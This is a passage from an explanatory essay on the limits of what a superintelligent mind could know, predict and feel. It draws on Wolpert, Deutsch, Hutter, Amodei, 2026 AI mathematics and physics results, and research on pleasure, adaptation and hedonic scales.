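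Every such device has a question that it cannot answer correctly. Suppose the device must answer at 11 a.m. in a universe whose laws fix the future exactly. It is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the group of states that can follow from its answering yes. In effect, the question is "Will your answer be no?" Either answer is wrong, because the universe will be inside the group if the device answers yes and outside it if the device answers no.

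The result does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it holds even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Building more machines does not help. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues that if a second intellect takes the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer sends each question to the right one, all three together form a single device with an unanswerable question of its own.

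Wolpert next proves that two independent devices cannot both predict each other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice's answer will be yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob's answer will be no. Bob is right only if the two answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so Bob and Alice cannot both be right, however intelligent they are. In any group of independent devices, at most one can predict all the others.

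The theorem about pairs assumes that the devices can be set up separately, so that choosing a question for one doesn't restrict the choice for the other. Without that assumption, two devices may be able to predict each other. Wolpert also explains that the limits often make no practical difference, because for any single question about the universe there is a possible device that answers it, and people seldom need one that answers every question. The question Bob can't answer at 11 is about his own answer, which he can easily remember a minute later, but there is always a similar question about his next answer that he can't yet answer.

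### Deutsch's case for endless progress

Even if no mind can finish learning, a mind might still be unable to learn forever. But David Deutsch (2011) argues in *The beginning of infinity* that explanations can keep improving without end, subject only to the laws of physics.

Deutsch's argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people learn by proposing explanations and correcting the mistakes in them. Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity* quotes Deutsch as saying, "Error correction is the beginning of infinity." A good explanation also covers far more than the cases that inspired it. Deutsch adds that if physics permits something, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving it. On this view, no problem is permanently too hard to solve, so progress need never stop.

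One objection is that science does not accumulate knowledge, because new theories replace old ones. Einstein's theory of gravity makes almost the same predictions as Newton's in most situations but explains them completely differently. The essay *Book Review* gives Deutsch's answer that progress consists in explaining more, which Einstein's theory does. However, Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* calls his treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature" and finds that he does not do justice to alternative views.

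Even if Deutsch is right, he has not shown that anyone could know everything. The sive.rs reading notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* describe the book's core idea as unbounded progress in which people "will eventually figure out everything". These two outcomes are incompatible, because progress in knowledge would stop if people ever figured out everything.

### Endless progress with a finite memory

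Deutsch's claim depends on what physics permits, and physics may not permit unlimited memory. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If two bodies of knowledge would leave it in the same state, nothing in the mind distinguishes them, so the mind can have at most 2ⁿ different bodies of knowledge, one at a time. With three bits, the limit is eight, so a mind that always moved to a better body of knowledge, and therefore never returned to an earlier one, could improve at most seven times.

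A short explanation can cover infinitely many facts, as a defender of endless progress might point out. For example, we can tell whether any whole number is even by checking whether its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. But a mind can know a rule without knowing everything that follows from it. Wolpert gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines the primes, but the person may have no idea what they are.

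The memory limit applies to the explanations themselves. Only finitely many sets of explanations fit into *n* bits, so there is at least one that no other improves on. A mind that reached it could make no further progress without more memory. Better compression would help the mind reach that set, but it would not add states to the memory.

A mind that forgets can keep learning forever, in a weaker sense. It could learn the weather every morning and erase it every night, and never know more than before. Notebooks and other people's minds do not avoid the limit on memory, because they are part of a civilisation's total memory.

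If the reachable universe can store 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits, the number of possible states is a 1 followed by about 2.5 × 10¹²¹ zeros. The number of possible improvements is therefore finite, though probably larger than any civilisation will have the energy to reach.

Deutsch could reject the assumption that memory is finite, as he did in 1997. If the cosmic event horizon disappears, a civilisation's memory might be able to keep growing. Its knowledge could then grow without limit, though it would always be finite.

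## How far more intelligence produces more knowledge

A civilisation with room for more knowledge still has to acquire it. Greater intelligence helps most when the answer follows from what the thinker already knows, as in a board game or a mathematical proof. It helps less when finding the answer means waiting for events, as when a doctor testing a drug waits to see whether patients improve.

### Intelligence with a maximum

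Hutter asks whether intelligence itself has an upper limit, and starts with a world that contains only games of noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, and a player who thinks each one through never loses, which is the best anyone can do. Faster computers would make the players quicker, but no more intelligent.

Chess also has a best strategy. In principle, a player could find it by following every line of play to the end and then working backwards, choosing the move with the best guaranteed result at each turn. But chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so in practice programs can only get closer to perfect play. Hutter suspects that the universe contains enough matter for a perfect chess player but not for a perfect player of the board game Go. This fits the limits on memory. At one bit per atom, the Milky Way's ordinary matter could easily store a table of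 the best move in every chess position. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than the 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits that the reachable universe could store. A short rule for perfect play would make the table unnecessary, but there may be no such rule.

For the real world, Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give every agent a score:

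Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*μ*) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. The score lies between 0 and 1.

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. At every step, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require solving the halting problem, but real agents can approach its score.

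Even AIXI needs evidence. If a coin toss leaves no trace, AIXI can only guess the result.

A maximum score does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because humans may be far below the maximum. Hutter doubts that people are close to it, though he cannot exclude the possibility. He adds that a tiny advantage in score might decide which agents survive or hold power, as a split second can decide a race. Intelligence could therefore change the world enormously as it approached the maximum.

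### Turning a maximum into an infinity

A change of scale can make a limited quantity look infinite. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program's score *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. Hutter points out that we could plot 1/(1 − *I*) instead. A score of 0.9 then becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite. The new graph has a mathematical singularity at the end of the year, even though the program's play hasn't changed.

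Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program that gains 0.001 is only slightly better. But the other scale is useful too. If *I* is the share of tasks that a system gets right, 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of tasks per mistake, and the difference between one mistake in 100 tasks and one in 1,000 would matter a great deal to airline passengers. Infinity on that scale, however, means only that the system makes no mistakes.

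Rescaling can also make an unbounded quantity bounded. Even if *x* grows without limit, *x*/(1 + *x*) never reaches 1. A reader can therefore learn little from a graph of machine intelligence about how much a machine could know, unless the graph's author explains what the scale measures.

### Getting more out of the same evidence

If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it gets fewer observations for each hour of thought. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a one-day wait for a cell culture as about 2,700 years. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much any thinker can do with a fixed amount of information.

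In simple cases, statisticians can calculate that limit. Suppose someone wants to know how often a slightly bent coin lands heads. After *n* tosses, the best estimate is typically wrong by about 1/(2√*n*), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many tosses. A theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased way of analysing the same tosses can do better. A superintelligence could improve on the estimate only by using other information, such as the coin's exact shape.

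Intelligence helps much more with choosing what to observe. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals causes an allergic reaction in a cell sample, and each test takes a month. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. A better experimenter tests 500 together, works out which half contains the cause, keeps halving that group, and finishes within ten tests. Nobody can guarantee to finish in fewer, because each test has two possible results, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining candidates.

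An even better experimenter can finish in one month by running all ten tests at once. The experimenter gives each chemical a ten-digit binary number, then includes in the first test every chemical whose first digit is 1, in the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The tests that produce a reaction show which digits of the responsible chemical's number are 1. Planning has cut more than 80 years to a month, but more planning can't cut it further because each test takes a month. This method also requires the experimenter to know all ten tests in advance. If the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, they have to happen in sequence.

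### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, applies similar reasoning to science as a whole in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such systems would transform the world almost at once and the idea that they would make little difference because data and social obstacles hold everything back.

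Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Extra intelligence likewise adds little when something else is scarcer, and he lists five candidates:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
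- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and institutions slow down even technologies that work well, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

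Amodei expects intelligence to eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but not the laws of physics. Scientists might, for instance, experiment on cells instead of animals, or build a larger accelerator sooner.

He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

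The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of the delay came from a lack of data. Biologists worked out what CRISPR was for only in the 2000s, after they had collected enough viral DNA to notice that bacteria carried matching pieces of it. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which of the many curiosities of the 1980s deserved attention. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is an informed guess, as he says himself.

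He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, but a single year leaves too little time for a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

### Chaos and the price of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists need starting measurements precise enough to absorb five more doublings, so the initial error has to be 2⁵ = 32 times smaller. In general,

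extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

| How much further ahead | Improvement in precision needed |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 32 times |
| 30 days | About 33,000 times |
| 100 days | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 1 year | About 9 × 10⁵⁴ times |

The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Better reasoning can still correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but once the model is perfect, only better measurements can improve its forecasts.

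Chaos makes some systems unpredictable much sooner than others. Errors in predicting the orbits of the inner planets take about ten million years to grow tenfold, so astronomers can calculate eclipses thousands of years ahead. Chaos also leaves averages predictable. Next July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, though nobody can say today whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

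### Problems whose cost grows exponentially

Some questions could be answered without observations but require too much computation. Consider a search in which each extra item doubles the number of combinations to check. A supercomputer that checks 10¹⁸ combinations per second can handle 80 items in two weeks. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, could check one combination per operation, it would handle 188 items in the same time. A machine about 5 × 10³² times faster could therefore search only a little more than twice as many items.

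A clever method sometimes avoids checking every combination. In 2006 the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues proved they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so no physical computer could have tried them all.

Other problems have no such shortcut. In 1981 the computer scientists Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for a version of chess on boards of any size, every general method of finding perfect play takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Unlike with undecidable questions, a machine could in principle find the answer for any board, but even a more intelligent machine soon reaches boards that are too large for it.

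### Mathematics in 2026

AI has made major progress in mathematics despite both kinds of limit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make partial progress on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

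*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Its solutions cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. Most of the results are general proofs, while 21% are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research at this level.

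The model attempted about 4,000 problems, made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. Longer attempts might have solved more, so the failures don't show the model's limits. They also don't show whether mathematics gets harder fast enough to cancel out further gains in intelligence, as can happen in other research.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes it as a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had already confirmed it in more than 12 trillion cases, but there are infinitely many, so checking cases could never prove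 it.

The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed.

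According to press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI's model mostly worked alone for a few hours at a time, but Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Expert direction still mattered for the hardest problem, even though the work needed no laboratory.

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is also different from understanding why. As Torres notes, the checks do not explain the proof. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it relied on 13 intermediate statements that it did not prove. If progress consists of better explanations, as Deutsch holds, much of the work remains. AI can speed up that work too, as the shorter proof shows.

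### Calculations in physics

AI has also become very good at the parts of physics that resemble mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each agent attempted every problem twice without human help, once with internet access and once without.

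With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. Without it, Astra solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. The one problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Scientists often have to infer a law from data in this way, but this question also involved some wordplay, so the failure is only weak evidence about how agents handle such problems in general.

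Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower scores in *PHYRD*. Without outside help, five models solved between 19% and 74% of 43 problems that changed the assumptions of published work. Some conceptual errors persisted even when the models had tools. Marking may explain part of the difference, because *PHYRD* assessed each part of a solution, whereas TheoPhysEval counted only the final answer, which can be right even if some of the reasoning is wrong.

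By October 2026, AI agents working alone had made several major breakthroughs in mathematics but none in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues think this is because calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has proposed a theory, asked an interesting question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In their experience, current agents often choose dull questions and are poor at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. They stress that this is only an impression, and newer models may do better. But however good agents become at choosing questions, they will still need measurements to find out which theory describes the universe.

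### The length of a drug trial

Medicine has some of the longest waits for evidence. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug that treats scarring of the lungs. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The researchers have to recruit patients and then wait to see whether their lungs decline more slowly, and a more intelligent analyst could not know the results before they happened.

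A more intelligent designer could shorten the trial by finding a better drug. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the drug's effect compared with the natural variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect therefore needs only about a ninth as many patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after about nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. For an excellent new drug, he expects the whole process to take about a year.

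Knowledge that follows from what people already know could therefore grow extremely fast, as it did in mathematics in 2026. Knowledge that depends on new observations will probably also grow faster, through better experiments and more of them at once, but scientists will still have to wait for the things they observe to happen. The most ambitious promises about the singularity would take the longest to check. Researchers would have to wait about 20 years to see whether a treatment adds 20 healthy years to people's lives, unless some earlier sign reliably predicted the result. Directly testing a treatment said to let people live for a thousand years would take a thousand years, and no trial could confirm that a treatment lets them live for ever.

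## How intense one mind's pleasure could be

A mind that could redesign itself might feel better at once, because pleasure, unlike knowledge, does not depend on evidence from the outside world. How much better it could feel depends on what produces pleasure and on whether the intensity of pleasure has a maximum. It is also unclear what it means to say that one pleasure is a thousand times as strong as another.

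### The "pleasure centres"

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In Olds's later experiments, some rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. Olds called these areas pleasure centres, and it seemed that electrical stimulation might one day give people endless pleasure.

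In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into the brains of patients in institutions, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. The patients had conditions such as epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression, and Heath hoped to find the source of their disorders and perhaps cure them. Some could stimulate themselves by pressing a button. One young man, whom Heath described as euphoric, pressed it about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. Another man said the current felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He pressed the button frantically to try to reach one but never did, which he sometimes found frustrating.

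Heath studied only a few patients, all of them ill, and no ethics committee would approve his experiments today. But the second man's account shows why button-pressing is a poor measure of pleasure. Pressing the button indicates that a person or a rat wants more of the current, but people can want something badly without enjoying it much, as many smokers do.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a way to study wanting, the pull towards a reward, separately from liking, the pleasure of having it. To measure liking in rats, researchers film their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when sugar reaches their tongues.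 Electrical brain stimulation that makes rats eat greedily does not make them lick their lips more often.

*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) concludes that wanting comes from a large network spread across the brain, while liking comes from a few small "hedonic hotspots". On this view, sweetness enters the brain as a mere sensation, and the hotspots add what Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* calls a "pleasure gloss".

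*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a hotspot in rats of about 0.8 cubic millimetres. When researchers injected it with a drug that acts on the same receptors as morphine, the rats showed more liking for sugar. The same drug injected a little farther forward in the brain made them show less. Researchers are still finding hotspots. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) maps one in a region that receives signals about smell.

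Human evidence also connects pleasure with the brain's natural opioids. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money. It also reduced activity in reward-related parts of the brain when the volunteers received the reward, but not while they waited for it.

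The circuits for liking are also easier to disrupt than those for wanting. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Engineers trying to increase a mind's pleasure enormously might produce extreme craving instead if they judged their success by how eagerly the mind sought an experience.

### Adaptation to good and bad luck

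Getting what one wants may also improve mood only temporarily. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people tend to return to a stable level of happiness after good or bad events, an idea now known as the hedonic treadmill.

In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues published a famous test. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed within the past year. Each person rated their happiness from 0 to 5:

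| Group | Present happiness | Pleasure in everyday activities |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in things like eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although popular accounts say they had returned to normal. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's happiness was returning to an earlier level.

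Later studies followed the same people for years and found that adaptation depends on the event. In 2003, the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues reported that Germans who married became slightly more satisfied with their lives, but that on average the gain faded within about two years. In 2007, Lucas published a study of 679 people who had become disabled, whose satisfaction fell substantially and recovered little. The data covered about seven years before the disability and seven years after. In 2020, the economist Erik Lindqvist and two colleagues reported that Swedish lottery players who had won large prizes 5 to 22 years earlier were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

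These studies show that a change in circumstances can have lasting but usually modest effects. They provide little evidence about the strongest pleasure a mind could feel because, as *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) notes, people can get used to a pleasure over time even if it was extraordinarily intense at first.

### Pearce's plan to raise the whole range

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce (1995) proposes changing people's brains rather than their circumstances. He blames the hedonic treadmill on feedback in the brain that dampens good moods. He would weaken this feedback, first with drugs and later by editing genes, until nobody suffers and everyone is happier than anyone is now. He calls a hundredfold increase in the capacity for wellbeing a "modest" beginning, and expects later generations to intensify their joy "indefinitely".

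Pearce argues that people who were always blissful could still notice danger and learn from mistakes, because a mood carries information through its changes, not its absolute level. A drop from wonderful to very good could serve as a warning, as a drop from content to miserable does now. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he gave an illustrative scale on which human experience now runs from −10 to +10 and engineered minds might range from +70 to +100. He means biological minds, since he doubts that digital computers can be conscious.

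The biology is harder than Pearce's early plan suggests. He proposed multiplying the cells of the dopamine system, which by his count has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. He warned that dopamine is not a "pleasure molecule", but on Berridge's account, adding many more dopamine cells would mainly increase wanting. Pearce told Raal that "desire centers" would be a better name for the pleasure centres, and that opioids are more closely involved in mood. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor to his manifesto, describes the genetics of suffering as "vastly more complex than imagined in 1995". Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on a person's usual level of happiness.

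One woman's genes have nevertheless greatly reduced her pain and anxiety. At 66, Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, had hand surgery that normally causes severe pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she rated her pain afterwards as 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol. Burns and cuts had never hurt her, and chilli peppers gave her only a "pleasant glow". She said she never panicked, and she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

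Cameron has a common variant of a gene called *FAAH* and is missing a stretch of DNA next to it. The gene produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later worked out how the missing DNA makes the gene less active (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023). Imitating the effect has proved difficult, and drugs that block the enzyme have failed in trials as painkillers.

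Cameron's case supports Pearce's claim that a person can live well with very little pain or fear, but it also shows the danger of losing pain's warnings without a replacement. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it, and one of her hips had badly deteriorated without hurting. She also reported frequent memory lapses. Habib and colleagues describe her as cheerful and optimistic, not constantly ecstatic. Her genes seem to have removed many of the worst feelings humans can have, but there is no evidence that they let her feel more intense pleasure than other people can.

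### Why a finite mind has a most pleasant state

Even a perfectly engineered mind would have a limit if its size and energy were finite. The argument has four steps:

1. What a mind feels depends entirely on its physical state, so it cannot feel more pleasure without some physical difference.
2. Because its memory is limited, a mind of finite size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states.
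3. A feeling may need a stretch of time, such as a second. But a finite mind can go through only finitely many states in a second, so the number of possible one-second experiences is also finite.
4. If every experience in a finite collection can be ranked by how pleasant it is, at least one has nothing above it.

Sandberg and Manheim reason similarly about value in general. They argue that in a finite universe, the best possible state can be only finitely many steps above the worst.

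Someone who thinks that minds are not physical can reject the first step of the argument. One could also reject the last step by holding that the joys of music and friendship cannot be compared with each other. Even then, a finite mind would have several experiences that no other could surpass, instead of one, and its pleasure could not keep increasing forever.

A more serious gap is that the argument gives the number of steps but not their size. A mind with only two states might feel nothing in one and either mild pleasure or unimaginable ecstasy in the other. Counting the steps does not even rule out a state of infinite pleasure.

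Sandberg and Manheim answer that finite numbers can represent a preference for something "infinitely better". Suppose a mind will have at most 1,000 hours of comfort and would give up all of them for one hour of bliss. Scoring each hour of comfort as 1 and each hour of bliss as 1,001 matches the mind's choices exactly. These scores are enough for making decisions, but they do not prove that the bliss itself is finite, because they only describe what the mind would choose.

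A better reply is that infinite pleasure could not be told apart from a huge finite amount. A feeling can affect what a mind remembers, says or does only through the mind's physical state, and a finite mind has no state that could record the difference. Even a sincere report of infinite bliss would therefore not be good evidence that it existed. People who take 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic drug, often describe "infinite consciousness". In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) takes their reports of extreme intensity seriously but says that no experience really has infinite consciousness. He suggests it seems infinite because it lacks internal boundaries, as the surface of a ring doughnut might seem endless to a flat creature living on it.

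### How high the maximum could be

The most intense pleasure a mind could feel might be far stronger than anything people feel now. After a brain cell fires, it needs a brief pause before it can fire again, so there is some limit to how active a human brain can be. But this does not show how much pleasure a brain would feel at that limit.

Evolution gives some reason to think that stronger pleasures than humans feel are possible. Brain activity uses energy, so natural selection would favour pleasures just strong enough to guide behaviour. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* discusses this as an argument that human pleasures vary only within a narrow range. If the argument is right, the strongest human pleasure reflects what was useful to our ancestors, and other arrangements of matter might produce much stronger pleasure.

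A larger mind would not necessarily feel stronger pleasure. Doubling its memory from *N* to 2*N* bits would square the maximum number of states it could be in, but it might use the extra states to distinguish more shades of the same joy. Its maximum pleasure would rise only if intensity depended on something that grew with the mind, such as the number of cells producing pleasure, and nobody knows whether it does.

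If intensity does grow with size, one might try to increase it forever by enlarging the mind. Its pleasure would then be only potentially infinite, and the limits on matter and energy would apply to it as they do to memory. Signals also can't travel faster than light, which takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the width of the Earth and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Long before a mind grew as wide as the galaxy, its parts might influence one another so slowly that they were really separate minds.

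### What "a thousand times more pleasure" means

Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a natural zero and equal units, so one rope can be a thousand times as long as another. The Celsius scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Finishing positions in a race give only an order, so the runner in second place may be an inch or a mile behind the winner.

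Pleasure seems to have a natural zero, where an experience feels neither good nor bad. It is less clear that it has a unit. There are several ways to define "a thousand times as pleasant":

| Method | What would count as a thousand times | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting noticeable steps | A thousand times as many barely noticeable increases above neutral | The steps may not be equal |
| Trading against time | One minute is worth 1,000 minutes of the milder pleasure | Twice as long may not be twice as good |
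| Trading against risk | A 1-in-1,000 chance of it, and otherwise a neutral experience, is as good as the milder pleasure for certain | People's choices also reflect how they feel about risk |
| Measuring the brain | The cells that produce pleasure are a thousand times as active | Pleasure may not be proportional to activity |

These methods can give very different answers. In Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, as Dostoevsky did. He says the few seconds of bliss before a seizure are worth ten years of life. If the bliss lasts ten seconds, judging its intensity by how much ordinary life he would trade for it makes it about 30 million times as intense as ordinary life. His brain cells could not have been 30 million times as active, because a neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second.

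Pearce's figures have the same problem. He told Raal that life at +70 would be "orders of magnitude richer" than the best experiences people have now, which he puts at +10. On a ratio scale, 70 is only seven times 10, so either he is exaggerating or his numbers do not mark equal steps.

The claim that a mind's pleasure could rise without limit is meaningful only if pleasure has equal units. If pleasures can only be ranked, any numbers that preserve the ranking are equally correct. Rescaling can then turn scores that never pass 1 into scores that have no limit, as in Hutter's chess example. If pleasure has equal units, rescaling can only change the size of the unit or move the zero, and neither change can turn a finite amount into an infinite one.

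### Logarithmic scales of pleasure and pain

Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, proposes that people's ratings of pleasure and pain are roughly logarithmic. Each extra point would then multiply the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount, as with earthquake magnitudes. He takes the idea partly from people who design pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, rated the stings from 1 to 4 and said that each point was like ten of the point below. A sting rated 4 would then be about a thousand times as painful as one rated 1. On a scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. These multipliers are rules of thumb rather than measurements, and they differ greatly, since a tenfold increase in pain takes one point on Schmidt's scale but five on the headache scale.

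The theory behind the proposal starts from Weber's law, that the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is proportional to its strength. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 105 will only just tell 200 from 210. Gómez-Emilsson describes two explanations. The senses may compress strong signals before a person feels them, so that the feeling grows more slowly than the signal. Or the feeling may grow without being compressed, while the person becomes worse at noticing small differences in it. He thinks the second is closer to the truth for pleasure and pain, but Weber's law fits both, so it cannot show which is right.

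*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* develops the proposal, claiming that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as strong as the mildest. Critics might object that this only relabels the scale. In response, the paper includes a thought experiment in which someone's pleasure increases by tiny amounts and every increase the person notices is counted. A mind with a wider range would notice more steps, so the difference in range is real. But if Gómez-Emilsson is right about Weber's law, the count would greatly understate the range. With noticeable steps of 5%, for example, a thousandfold increase in pleasure would take only about 142 steps.

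The main evidence is a small online survey from 2019, with 97 responses left after the researchers removed 13 that probably came from bots. Respondents rated their most intense pleasures and pains from 0 to 10, then said how many times as intense the strongest was as the next strongest. The most common peak pleasures were falling in love and the birth of a child. The median answer was twice as intense, for both pleasure and pain. If further steps in intensity were also doublings, seven steps would span a factor of 128. Among people whose answers on pleasure were clear enough to compare, 88% stated a ratio larger than the ratio between their two ratings.

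The researchers also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The intensity of the experiences followed a bell curve in one version and a lognormal curve in the other. A lognormal curve has many mild experiences and a few extremely strong ones. The lognormal version matched the survey better.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence:

- The gap between somebody's two strongest experiences says nothing about the gaps lower down. The best day of a life may be twice as good as the next best, while the next best is barely better than the third.
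- "Twice as intense" may be a figure of speech. If people use round numbers such as 2, 5 and 10 for any large difference, their answers could look lognormal even if their feelings were not.
- Before comparing the simulations with the survey, the researchers stretched all the results to run from 0 to 1. The match therefore concerns how the ratios are spread out, not how large they are.
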